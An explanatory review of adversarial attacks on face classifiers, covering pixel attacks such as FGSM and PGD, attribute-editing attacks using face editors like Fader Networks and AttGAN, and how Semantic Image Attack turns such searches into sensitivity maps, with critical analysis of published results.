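# Fooling face classifiers by editing facial attributes, and what the resulting sensitivity maps show

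## What does it mean to attack a face model through attributes instead of pixels?

A face model is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and outputs something about it, such as whether the person wears glasses or where the corners of the mouth are. These models score well on ordinary test photographs but fail badly on images designed to make them fail. The older way to make such an image is to add faint noise to the pixels, while a newer method edits attributes of the face, for example by adding lipstick or a beard, until the model makes a mistake.

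Lipstick and beards are attributes, which here means properties of a face that people can name. An attribute attack is a search over attribute values for an edited face on which the model errs; many papers call it a semantic attack. Developers have a use for these attacks even where they expect no attacker. If they record over thousands of faces which attributes the search moved, they get a sensitivity map: a bar chart with one bar per attribute, whose height stands for how strongly the model depends on it. (The name invites confusion with the heat maps that colour in the important pixels of a single image. A sensitivity map has no pixels in it.)

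### The models under attack, and CelebA

The literature covers three kinds of target model, the network under attack. One is an attribute classifier, which outputs the probability that a face has some attribute, such as eyeglasses. It errs when that probability is on the wrong side of one half.

A keypoint detector locates fixed points on the face, such as eye corners and lip edges. For each point, it outputs a grid of probabilities over the image. In *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) measure the detector's error as the mean squared difference between that grid and the correct one. The detector gives no yes-or-no answer for an attack to flip, so its failure is a matter of degree.

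A face verification model decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, computes how similar the two lists are, and compares the result with a threshold. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, used a recognition network called ArcFace in this way to look for duplicate photographs, with a threshold of 0.9. Verification uses a lower threshold because it must also match different photographs of the same person. A verification model can wrongly reject two photographs of the same person or wrongly accept photographs of two different people.

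Most attribute classifiers and face editors in this field were trained on one collection of celebrity photographs. MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* holds 202,599 images of 10,177 people, and each image is labelled with five landmark positions and 40 yes-or-no attributes. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built the dataset and describe it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. They hired a professional company to do the labelling, and they split the images by person so nobody in the test set also appears in the training set. Their classifier reached 99 per cent accuracy on eyeglasses and 66 per cent on oval faces.

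Part of that gap may lie in the labels. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images. The two disagreed about eyeglasses on only three images, all showing glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed about lipstick on 133 images, bangs on 150, pale skin on 237 and high cheekbones on 512, about as many as random guessing would produce. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95 per cent agreement. CelebA's own labels can be wrong even where people agree. The two annotators rarely differed over beards, but about 39 per cent of the images that CelebA marks as bearded showed no beard. The label "Male" records an impression from a photograph, so Luo and colleagues use the term "perceived gender". Because the target models and the editors both learn from these labels, "eyeglasses" has a more definite meaning than "pale skin" in an experiment on CelebA.

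### Pixel attacks

Training a network means lowering its loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives probability $p$ to the correct answer, the loss is $-\ln p$, which is zero when the model is certain and right and grows as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Training adjusts the network's weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. A pixel attack keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the loss.

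The attack also needs a budget, which limits how much the image may change. Without one, the easiest attack would be to swap in another photograph. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget allows every pixel value to change at once, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary 8-bit image has steps of 1/255, and Luo and colleagues use budgets from 1.5/255 to 4/255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap attack under this budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves every pixel the full distance that way:

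$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x = (0.60, 0.40)$, and a classifier computes $z = 4x_1 - 6x_2 + 0.3$. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns $z$ into a probability of eyeglasses. Here $z = 0.3$ and the probability is 0.574, so the classifier outputs "eyeglasses", which we assume is correct. The loss is 0.55 and its gradient is $(-1.70, 2.55)$, so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM does both and produces $(0.55, 0.45)$. This lowers $z$ to $-0.2$ and the probability to 0.45, so the classifier outputs "no eyeglasses". Each pixel changed by only 0.05, but their effects added up to a shift in $z$ of $0.05 \times (4 + 6) = 0.5$.

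A real photograph has far more values to add up: 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. If a linear classifier's weights average 0.01 in size, changing each value by up to 1.5/255 can shift $z$ by about 8.9, enough to lower the probability of the correct answer from 99.9 per cent to about 12 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness of deep networks to the same effect, arguing that these networks behave almost linearly. Random noise of equal size shifts $z$ much less because its effects tend to cancel.

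For a linear classifier the FGSM step is the worst one possible within the budget. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at each, and pulls back any pixel that has left the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

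The $\Pi$ stands for that pulling back, which is called projection. With steps of 0.02, the first pixel of the toy image goes from 0.60 to 0.58, then to 0.56, then to 0.54, which the projection resets to 0.55. PGD succeeded more often than FGSM when Luo and colleagues attacked an eyeglasses classifier. With a budget of 1.5/255, the success rates were 28 per cent for FGSM and 50 per cent for 200 steps of PGD; at 4/255, they were 79 and almost 100 per cent.

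Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be using only gradients. For each of five test images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the budget, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. A much worse image could still exist somewhere in the allowed region, but the result suggests that gradient methods are unlikely to find it.

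All of this requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. An outsider attacking a company's face recognition service can usually only send images and read the outputs, or use attacks computed on another model. Developers testing their own model already have its weights. Luo and colleagues want to diagnose a known model, so they assume white-box access and leave attacks without it to later work.

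### Attribute attacks

An attribute attack puts a second network, the editor, in front of the target model. The editor $G(x, a)$ takes a face $x$ and a vector $a$ with one number per attribute, and draws that face with those attributes. In the main experiments of Luo and colleagues, $a$ has 15 entries between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and values in between give a fainter version of the attribute. The attacker changes $a$, though Luo and colleagues also change the pixels under a separate budget. Because the editor is differentiable, the attacker can backpropagate the loss through the target model and the editor to find how changing each attribute would affect it. If the gradient for lipstick is positive, for example, slightly more lipstick would raise the loss. The attacker can then step and clip as in PGD.

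In a pixel attack, the budget keeps the change hard to see. When the attack changes attribute values instead, the budget keeps them within the range where the editor produces believable faces, because extreme values badly distort the image. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues ran some of the first optimised attacks of this kind in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*. They accept that a viewer will notice the difference between the original and edited pictures, and require only that the edited one look natural.

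An attribute attack has 15 numbers to adjust, compared with 150,528 for a pixel attack, and its changes are visible, but a person can interpret them. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the noise pattern that does the most damage to a simple classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s. At a budget of 0.25, it raises the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, yet a human observer would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. When an attribute attack succeeds, the developer can describe the failure in a sentence, such as "this eyeglasses classifier fails on people with lipstick", and can collect photographs of people with lipstick.

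In a well-known precursor from 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues computed a colour pattern, printed it on eyeglass frames, and showed that people who wore the frames could fool face recognition models. The supplement to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* describes a version in which a generative network adds the glasses. The attack with printed frames relies on the pattern, and plain black frames of the same shape would not be expected to have the same effect. It is therefore closer to a pixel attack that makes large changes only within the frames than to an attack on the attribute "eyeglasses". Editing the attribute adds glasses of the kind that occur in the training photographs. If the model then fails, it probably has trouble with ordinary people in ordinary glasses.

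### How an editor redraws a face

*AttGAN* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2017) introduced the editor that Luo and colleagues use. An encoder compresses the photograph into a latent code, a list of coordinates in the network's internal, or latent, space. A decoder then draws a face from that code and the attribute vector. The editor is hard to train because hardly anyone has photographs of one person in the same pose and light with and without a beard, so there is no correct edited picture to compare the output with.

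He and colleagues use other constraints instead. A separate attribute classifier, trained on real photographs, has to detect the requested attributes in the edited image. If the request matches the attributes the face already has, the output has to reproduce the input as closely as possible. This trains the network to preserve whatever the attribute list leaves out, such as identity and background. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, pushes the decoder towards realistic images. StarGAN, which appeared within days of AttGAN, shares some of these constraints but doesn't use a latent code. It edits the face, edits it back, and has to recover the original.

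*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), by Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila, introduced StyleGAN, a network that instead draws new faces from random codes, without an input photograph or attribute list. A mapping network first converts the random code into a second code, in a space called W, which sets the "style" of the picture at each layer of the generator. This step is meant to reduce entanglement, the tendency of one change to cause others. Random input codes have to follow the distribution of the training faces, and Karras and colleagues argue that this makes some entanglement unavoidable. Codes in W don't have that restriction. *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020) describes a further variant that gives each layer its own code, so that an edit can alter the coarse structure of a face or only its fine detail.

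None of these coordinates comes with a name, so somebody has to find out where in the space "eyeglasses" lies. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) gives a recipe:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and keep their codes, each of 512 numbers.
2. Run an attribute predictor over the faces and pick the 10,000 with the highest scores for eyeglasses and the 10,000 with the lowest.
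3. Train a linear classifier on 70 per cent of these codes to separate the two groups. Its boundary is a flat surface through the latent space.

*InterFaceGAN* (2020) describes the attribute as flipping when a code crosses that surface, so moving a code at right angles to the surface adds or removes glasses. An attacker can search along such directions as they would over $a$, with a limit on how far the code may move. To edit an existing photograph, the attacker must first find a code from which StyleGAN redraws that face, and the copy is seldom exact.

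### The correct answer has to survive the edit

Joshi and colleagues define a successful attack as an edited image $G(x, a)$ for which the target model's output differs from its output on $x$. By itself, that definition doesn't require the new output to be wrong. This is harmless in a pixel attack, because a change of one or two brightness steps can't add glasses to a face. But if an attribute edit adds eyeglasses and an eyeglasses classifier changes its output to "eyeglasses", the classifier is right and the attack hasn't exposed an error. Luo and colleagues address this by allowing almost no change in the attribute that the target model classifies while they vary the others.

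An attribute attack reveals a real error only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and which edits do so depends on the target model's task. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, the editor puts glasses on a woman's face and a gender classifier changes its output to "male". Glasses have no bearing on the correct answer, so the classifier is wrong. If the editor added a beard instead, the correct answer would no longer be obvious. For a keypoint detector, adding a moustache is a fair edit as long as the lips stay where they were. If the mouth also opens a little, the old coordinates are out of date, and the mismatch is wrongly counted as the detector's error. For face verification, the edited face must still belong to the same person, and it's hard to say how far a nose can change before it doesn't.

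The change that breaks the condition may be one the attacker didn't ask for. He et al. describe an earlier editor that computed "blond hair" as the average difference between the codes of faces with and without it. Most of the blond people in its training photographs were women, and adding blond hair to a man always turned him into a woman.

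## How does an attack search over attributes, and how often does it succeed?

Joshi and colleagues gave the first full account of such a search in 2019, and later papers call their method SPT. They connected an editor to a gender classifier and used the classifier's gradient to choose how to edit a given photograph, changing only the attributes on a short list. Song and colleagues had fooled a gender classifier a year earlier, but with faces their network generated from scratch. Others had searched through a grid of possible edits, which soon becomes impractical because ten values for each of six attributes means a million edited images per photograph.

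### The search loop

The attacker starts with a photograph, its label, a vector of attribute values, the editor and the target model. Neither network's weights change during the attack. Each round has four steps:

1. The editor redraws the photograph with the current attribute values.
2. The target model scores the redrawn face, and the attacker computes a loss from the scores.
3. The attacker backpropagates the loss through the target model and the editor to the attribute vector, and adjusts the values to lower the loss.
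4. The editor redraws the face with the new values. If the target model now gives it a different label from the original photograph, the attack has succeeded and the search stops.

Otherwise another round begins, up to a fixed maximum. The loss is not the one used in training, which an attacker would want to raise. It is a margin, adapted from a pixel attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and the attacker wants to lower it:

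$$L = \max\left(0,\ s_{\text{orig}} - \max_{t \neq \text{orig}} s_t\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{orig}}$ is the target model's score for the original label and $s_t$ is its score for another label. The loss is positive while the original label leads and reaches zero when another label catches up. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order. In that form the loss would be zero from the start for every correctly classified face, and the search would never move.)

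Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 2.0 for "female" and 0.5 for "male", so the loss, which is the margin between the two scores, is 1.5. If each unit of the eyeglasses attribute lowers the first score by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.6, it reduces the margin by 1.0. The label then flips once the eyeglasses value has risen by slightly more than 1.5. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on the range of values the attacker may use. It would fail on this face if the editor only accepted values from 0 (no glasses) to 1 (glasses).

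Joshi and colleagues adjust the values with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01. Adam typically moves a value by about the learning rate in each round, so a change of 1.5 would take about 150 rounds. They also tried plain gradient descent and RMSProp, but Adam succeeded most often and gave sharper images.

### The editors

Most of the experiments use an editor called a Fader Network. Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, designed it so that a user could adjust a face with sliders, as on a mixing desk. Like AttGAN, it has an encoder and a decoder. If the latent code already contains information about the glasses, the decoder can redraw the face from the code alone, and moving the eyeglasses slider does nothing.

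Lample and colleagues deal with this by training a discriminator on the code instead of the picture. The discriminator learns to predict from the code whether the person wears glasses, while the encoder learns to produce codes that make this prediction fail. The decoder then has to get the information from the slider. A weight controls how strongly training pushes the encoder to make the prediction fail. If the weight is too high, the pictures blur, and if it is too low, the sliders have little effect.

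During training, the decoder receives each attribute as a pair of numbers, such as (1, 0) for a face without glasses and (0, 1) for a face with them. Joshi and colleagues add a fixed layer that turns a single value $a$ into the pair $(1-a, a)$, so that the gradient can reach $a$. They limit $a$ to between −3 and 3 to keep the images valid. At the upper end the decoder receives (−2, 3), which is far from both pairs it was trained with.

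Even ordinary slider settings don't always produce a believable face. Lample and colleagues showed 64-by-64 images to online workers and asked whether each was a real photograph. In the glasses test, the workers accepted 88.6 per cent of real photographs and 78.8 per cent of faces that the network had redrawn without changing anything. They accepted only 45.3 per cent of faces when the network had added or removed glasses, and 31.4 per cent when it had added or removed a smile. An attack that pushes a slider to 3 would probably produce believable faces even less often.

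Joshi and colleagues built three attacks from Fader Networks. The single-attribute attack uses a network with one slider, for an attribute such as eyeglasses or age. The multi-attribute attack uses one network with three sliders and searches over them jointly. Multi-attribute networks are hard to train because attributes tend to occur together in real faces, and He and colleagues found that these networks produce blurry pictures. The cascaded attack avoids that training problem by chaining three single-attribute networks, which change the glasses, then the age, then the nose. It also searches over the three sliders jointly. Its pictures are less sharp because each network adds reconstruction error.

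A fourth attack uses AttGAN, which produced sharper pictures and handled more attributes. The available AttGAN has 13 attributes, including gender. An attack on a gender classifier must not change gender, since that would change the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore mask every attribute outside the chosen five or six and keep the remaining values between −1 and 1.

### Results on a gender classifier

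The target classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers, trained on CelebA. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 99.7 per cent according to the paper, but 95.6 per cent according to the supplement. This discrepancy hardly matters because the attacks lowered accuracy by far more. Joshi and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen test photographs and counted how many of the edited faces the classifier still labelled correctly.

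They compared the search with a much simpler attack, which Logan Engstrom and colleagues had used for rotated and shifted images. The simpler attack draws ten random slider settings for each photograph and keeps the one with the highest loss. Lower accuracy in either column means a stronger attack.

| Editor | Attributes the attack may change | Accuracy after gradient search (%) | Accuracy after worst of ten random edits (%) |
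|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, single | eyeglasses | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, single | age | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Fader, single | nose shape | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Fader, multi | eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, multi | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Fader, multi | eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0 | 87.0 |
| Fader, cascaded | eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0 | 55.6 |
| Fader, cascaded | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0 | 93.0 |
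| AttGAN | eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| AttGAN | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4 | 40.4 |

The search fooled the classifier on nearly half the faces when it could move only the eyeglasses slider, and on 86 per cent when it could move only the nose-shape slider. Each attribute had its own editor, and moving the nose slider to 3 may not change a face by the same amount as moving the eyeglasses slider to 3, so the difference in success rates doesn't establish that the classifier depends more on noses than on glasses.

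The same attack worked less well on an age classifier with the same architecture. Editing a single attribute lowered accuracy to 70 per cent with eyeglasses, 61 per cent with gender and 48 per cent with nose shape. Networks with three sliders lowered it to between 7 and 28 per cent, and the cascades to between 30 and 42 per cent. As with the gender classifier, nose shape was the most effective single attribute, eyeglasses was the least effective, and every three-slider network lowered accuracy more than any single attribute. The cascades also lowered accuracy more than any single attribute on the age classifier, but on the gender classifier they were slightly less effective than nose shape alone.

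### When random edits do better

For every Fader Network in the table, the gradient search lowered the classifier's accuracy more than random edits did, usually by a wide margin. Blur from the editors can't by itself account for an accuracy of 3 per cent. Random edits pass through the same editors and pick up much the same blur, yet the classifier still labelled 81 to 96 per cent of those faces correctly in all but one case. The exception was the cascade of eyeglasses, age and nose shape, where random edits lowered accuracy to 55.6 per cent, so blur may account for more of the damage there.

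Random sampling beat the gradient search in one case, AttGAN with five attributes. Ten random edits reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8 per cent, while the gradient search reduced it only to 70.4. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this result, but they conclude less from it about their search than they could. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences that only appeared to work, lists warning signs of a failing attack. One is that random search with 100,000 samples or more finds errors where the gradient search finds none. In the AttGAN test, random search did better on average with only ten samples.

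The gradient search missed many edits that would have worked, and the attacker could have reached 32.8 per cent or lower. The 70.4 per cent is therefore not evidence that the classifier is robust to those five attributes. The search may have got stuck near its starting point because it moves in small steps, while random draws can land anywhere in the range.

It is also unclear how much adding eyebrows as a sixth attribute helped the attack. Accuracy under the gradient search fell by 31 points, which Joshi and colleagues credit to the extra attribute, but much of that fall may have come from the search running better the second time. Accuracy under random edits rose from 32.8 to 40.4 per cent. The worst possible edit can't have become less harmful, though, because an attacker with six attributes can leave one alone and make any edit available with five.

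One of the cascades has a similar problem. Editing eyeglasses, age and nose shape together reduced the classifier's accuracy to 18 per cent, but editing nose shape alone had reduced it to 14 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because passing the face through two more networks alters the image somewhat, but a thorough search over three attributes should rarely do worse than a search over one of them.

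### Comparison with pixel attacks

To compare attribute attacks with pixel attacks, Joshi and colleagues measured the largest change that their multi-attribute edits had made to any pixel. They then gave the pixel attacks that amount as their budget:

| Attack | Accuracy of the gender classifier (%) |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.6 |
| Rotations and shifts | 41.0 |
| PGD | 26.2 |
| Best single-attribute attack | 14.0 |
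| Best multi-attribute attack | 1.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 |

The budget does not apply to the rotations and shifts, which come from a grid search with its own default limits.

In these results, editing three attributes beats PGD and nearly matches Carlini–Wagner, the pixel attack that the margin loss comes from. But the comparison is hard to accept because the budget let the pixel attacks change every pixel by up to 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 87 per cent of the range. An edit that adds dark glasses changes some pixels by that much but leaves most of the face alone.

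With a budget this large, a pixel attack should hardly ever fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing attacks and defences, points out that a budget of half the pixel range is already enough to turn any photograph into a plain grey square. The classifier would then give every photograph the same label, and its accuracy could be no higher than the share of the more common gender. FGSM left accuracy at 91.6 per cent, so it was a very weak attack, probably because its single step was so long.

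PGD did better, but 26.2 per cent is still surprisingly high. Luo and colleagues later reached almost 100 per cent success with PGD against an eyeglasses classifier, on a budget about 55 times smaller. The target models differ, but such a large gap suggests that the PGD attack on the gender classifier was badly tuned. Carlini–Wagner is the more useful comparison because it lowers the same kind of loss, and it fooled the classifier on every face. Joshi and colleagues conclude that, for the same loss, an attacker limited to a few attributes is weaker than one who can change pixels.

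### Does a longer list of attributes make the attack stronger?

The paper says at one point that single-attribute attacks are more powerful than multi-attribute attacks. This must be a mistake, because the results show the opposite, and the paper argues in the next sentence that more freedom should make an attack more effective.

The best evidence for that argument comes from comparing Fader Networks that share an attribute. Attacks using only the eyeglasses slider lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52 per cent, and adding sliders for chubbiness and pale skin lowered it to 3 per cent. Random edits left accuracy at 89 per cent with either network, so the three-slider network wasn't simply producing worse pictures. Adding the same two sliders to the age slider lowered accuracy under attack from 35 to 1 per cent.

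Joshi and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data, where they could set the number of adjustable directions, $k$, exactly. They took one image of each handwritten digit, shrank it to 10 by 10 pixels, and generated 500 samples by adding random noise to these ten images. A small network learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a test accuracy of 99.6 per cent. They then attacked it in two ways:

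- The additive attack adds a combination of $k$ fixed patterns to the image, as a pixel attack would if it could use only those patterns.
- The multiplicative attack breaks the image down into $k$ patterns, rescales each one and puts them back together. It stands in for an editor, although a real editor keeps the rest of the photograph and this one discards it.

Accuracy fell as $k$ grew under both attacks, and the additive attack was stronger at every $k$. Passing the altered image through a non-linear function that sets negative values to zero weakened both attacks. Joshi and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

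They back up the experiment with a theorem about a simpler case. Two classes of data form round clouds with centres at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ and a spread of $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\hat{w}$ (a vector of length 1) assigns a point to a class by the sign of $\langle \hat{w}, x \rangle$. The attacker may add any combination of $k$ patterns, the columns of a matrix $U$, provided that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Theorem 1 limits the share $\beta$ of points that the attacker can push to the wrong side:

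$$\beta \le \exp\left(-\frac{(m - kc)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad m = \langle \hat{w}, \theta^* \rangle, \quad c = \|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|\hat{w}^T U\|_\infty\,\varepsilon$$

The margin $m$ is how far an average point lies on the correct side. Each pattern can push a point at most $c$ towards the wrong side, so $k$ patterns can push it at most $kc$. The bound holds as long as $kc \le m$.

If the margin is 3, the spread is 1 and the per-attribute term is 0.2, an attacker using one attribute can reduce the margin to 2.8, which gives a bound of $e^{-3.92}$, or about 0.02. With ten attributes, the margin falls to 1 and the bound rises to $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. With fifteen, the margin is 0 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative. This example keeps $c$ fixed, but in practice $c$ can change as $U$ gains columns.

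The theorem supports the experiments only loosely. It gives an upper bound on the error rate, and a higher bound doesn't mean that more errors occur. In the example with ten attributes, even an attacker who could use the full push of 2 on every point would cause errors on about 16 per cent of them, far below the bound of 61 per cent. The supplement restates the theorem with $\sqrt{k}$ in place of $k$, which would lower that bound to about 6 per cent, but the proof there ends with $k$. Most importantly, the theorem covers only linear classifiers and added patterns, whereas the gender classifier is a deep network and a face editor does much more than add fixed patterns to a photograph. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not apply directly to deep classifiers.

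### Distorted faces that the classifier gets right

Many of the attacks failed. Joshi and colleagues show faces that the gender classifier still labelled correctly after single-attribute edits had severely distorted them. They conclude that neural networks tolerate large changes of this kind much better than small changes to pixels, and ask whether requiring an edited face to look natural is itself a strong defence.

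The high accuracy on random Fader edits supports part of this conclusion, since these edits, even clumsy ones, usually didn't change the label. But a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find an edit that fools the classifier. In the AttGAN experiment, the gradient search failed on 70 per cent of the faces, yet ten random edits were enough to fool the classifier on about two thirds of them.

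## How does Semantic Image Attack turn an attack into a sensitivity map?

The search by Joshi and colleagues produces a set of edited faces, which someone must then inspect to find what they have in common. Luo and colleagues designed Semantic Image Attack (SIA) to record how much each attribute changes during the search. SIA changes all attributes at the same fixed rate and also makes small changes to the pixels. Averaging the recorded attribute changes over thousands of faces gives the sensitivity map.

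### One iteration

SIA starts from a photograph $x_0$ and its attribute vector $a_0$. CelebA's labels are yes or no, so each attribute value starts at 0 or 1. The editor $G$ is AttGAN. The loss $L$ is the target model's ordinary training loss, which SIA tries to raise, as PGD does. Each iteration has four steps:

1. AttGAN draws a face from the current photograph and attribute values, and the attacker computes the target model's loss on it.
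2. The attacker backpropagates the loss through both networks, to the attribute values and to the pixels of the photograph.
3. Every attribute value moves by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has left its allowed range goes back to the edge of it.
4. Every pixel value also moves by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any pixel that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to that limit.

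In symbols, with $\Pi_a$ and $\Pi_x$ for the two projections:

$$a_i = \Pi_a\left(a_{i-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_a L)\right), \qquad x_i = \Pi_x\left(x_{i-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

After the last iteration, $T$, AttGAN generates the final image, $\hat{x} = G(x_T, a_T)$. The pixel changes go into AttGAN's encoder with the photograph, so they affect the target model only through the face AttGAN generates. Luo and colleagues chose this order because adding noise to the finished image could spoil it.

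The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so an attribute with a gradient of 2.0 and one with a gradient of 0.01 move equally far. Luo and colleagues argue that SPT, Joshi and colleagues' method, produces unrealistic images because it doesn't control its step size. This overstates the difference a little, since Adam and RMSProp also even out the steps to some extent.

In the main experiments, $\eta$ is 0.25/255 and the search runs for 200 iterations. The pixel budget is 1.5/255, so a pixel can reach its limit in six steps. An attribute can change by at most 200 × 0.25/255 = 0.196, about a fifth of the way from absent to present.

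Some published results don't fit that last figure. The standard deviation of one classifier's sensitivities is 0.11, but numbers between 0 and 0.196 can't have a standard deviation above 0.098. Luo and colleagues may have used larger attribute steps in some runs than they state.

### The sensitivity vector

For each attribute, the sensitivity vector $s$ holds the average distance travelled over $N$ faces:

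$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\left|a_T^{(p)} - a_0^{(p)}\right|$$

(The published formula subtracts $a_1$, the vector after the first step, instead of $a_0$. Over 200 steps this makes almost no difference.)

Suppose an attack on a perceived-gender classifier can change only lipstick and bangs, in steps of 0.1. Face A is a man with neither, and face B is a woman with lipstick but no bangs. If the classifier associates lipstick with women, adding lipstick to A and removing it from B both raise the loss. For bangs on face A, the gradient changes sign between steps, which can happen because the attack recomputes it each time. On face B, the gradient always points toward removing bangs, but B has none, so the projection keeps returning the value to 0.

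| Face and attribute | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lipstick | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, lipstick | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A, bangs | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, bangs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sensitivity is 0.3 for lipstick and 0.05 for bangs. Without the absolute value, adding lipstick to one face and removing it from the other would cancel out, and the classifier would seem not to depend on lipstick. Luo and colleagues then divide each sensitivity by the sum of all the sensitivities, so the bars in this example would be at 86 and 14 per cent.

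Because all steps are the same length, a bar shows how steadily the attack pushed an attribute in one direction, not how much the attribute affected the classifier's output. The search runs for all 200 iterations even if the classifier fails after ten, so the distance includes any changes to the attribute after the attack succeeded.

### What the classifier maps show

The target classifiers are ResNet50 networks, a standard 50-layer design. Luo and colleagues started from weights pre-trained on general photographs and fine-tuned a separate network for each of eight CelebA labels: attractive, arched eyebrows, blurry, chubby, eyeglasses, male, no beard and sideburns. AttGAN controls 15 attributes: baldness, bangs, three hair colours, bushy eyebrows, eyeglasses, perceived gender, an open mouth, moustache, the absence of a beard, pale skin, youth, smiling and lipstick. For each map, Luo and colleagues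 ran SIA on the first 10,000 images in CelebA.

The perceived-gender classifier depends most on lipstick and beards. In some of the example pictures, edits to hair colour, skin colour or bangs also helped to change its output. Lipstick and age stand out for the eyeglasses classifier.

The gender result is easy to explain, because lipstick and beards are strongly associated with gender in photographs of celebrities. The eyeglasses classifier's sensitivity to lipstick is more surprising. One possible explanation is that CelebA has relatively few pictures of young women in glasses, so the network learned to treat signs of a young woman as evidence against glasses. The map can't confirm this, but a developer can use it to decide which photographs to count.

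The first 10,000 images belong to CelebA's training split, so the classifiers had already seen them. Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis on test images for two classifiers, perceived gender and heavy makeup, and gave the exact shares. These are the results for 10,000 test images:

| Attribute | Perceived-gender classifier (%) | Heavy-makeup classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.1 | 10.4 |
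| Beard | 15.0 | 12.2 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Eyeglasses | 8.4 | 12.9 |
| Moustache | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Age | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Bangs | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Open mouth | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Brown hair | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Pale skin | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Baldness | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Blond hair | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Black hair | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Smiling | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Perceived gender | left out | 4.2 |

If the gender classifier depended equally on all 14 attributes, each would account for 7.1 per cent of the movement. Lipstick and beard each account for about twice that, and together they make up 31 per cent. The rest is spread fairly evenly, and even smiling, the lowest, has half the equal share. The map therefore ranks the attributes but doesn't sort them into relevant and irrelevant ones.

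The heavy-makeup map is harder to trust. Eyeglasses rank first and lipstick only third, although lipstick is the attribute most obviously related to makeup. Lipstick, beard, eyeglasses and moustache are also in the top five of both maps. Both networks may depend on these four attributes, but AttGAN may also alter the picture more when it draws glasses or a beard than when it changes black hair, which could raise the sensitivity scores for glasses and beards with any target model.

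To check whether the maps depend on the sample, Luo and colleagues computed the gender map on three separate sets of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 test images. Lipstick's share was 15.9 per cent in the two smaller sets and 16.1 per cent in the largest, and no attribute's share varied by more than 0.4 percentage points. Two thousand faces are therefore enough for a stable map. However, all three sets use the same AttGAN editor, so an error from the editor would be just as stable.

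### Searching one attribute at a time

In a joint search, the attributes affect each other's gradients. For example, if the attack has already added enough lipstick to change the classifier's output, adding bangs may have a different effect than it would on the original face. Luo and colleagues therefore reran SIA on the gender classifier, varying one attribute at a time. The most sensitive attributes were the same as in the joint map.

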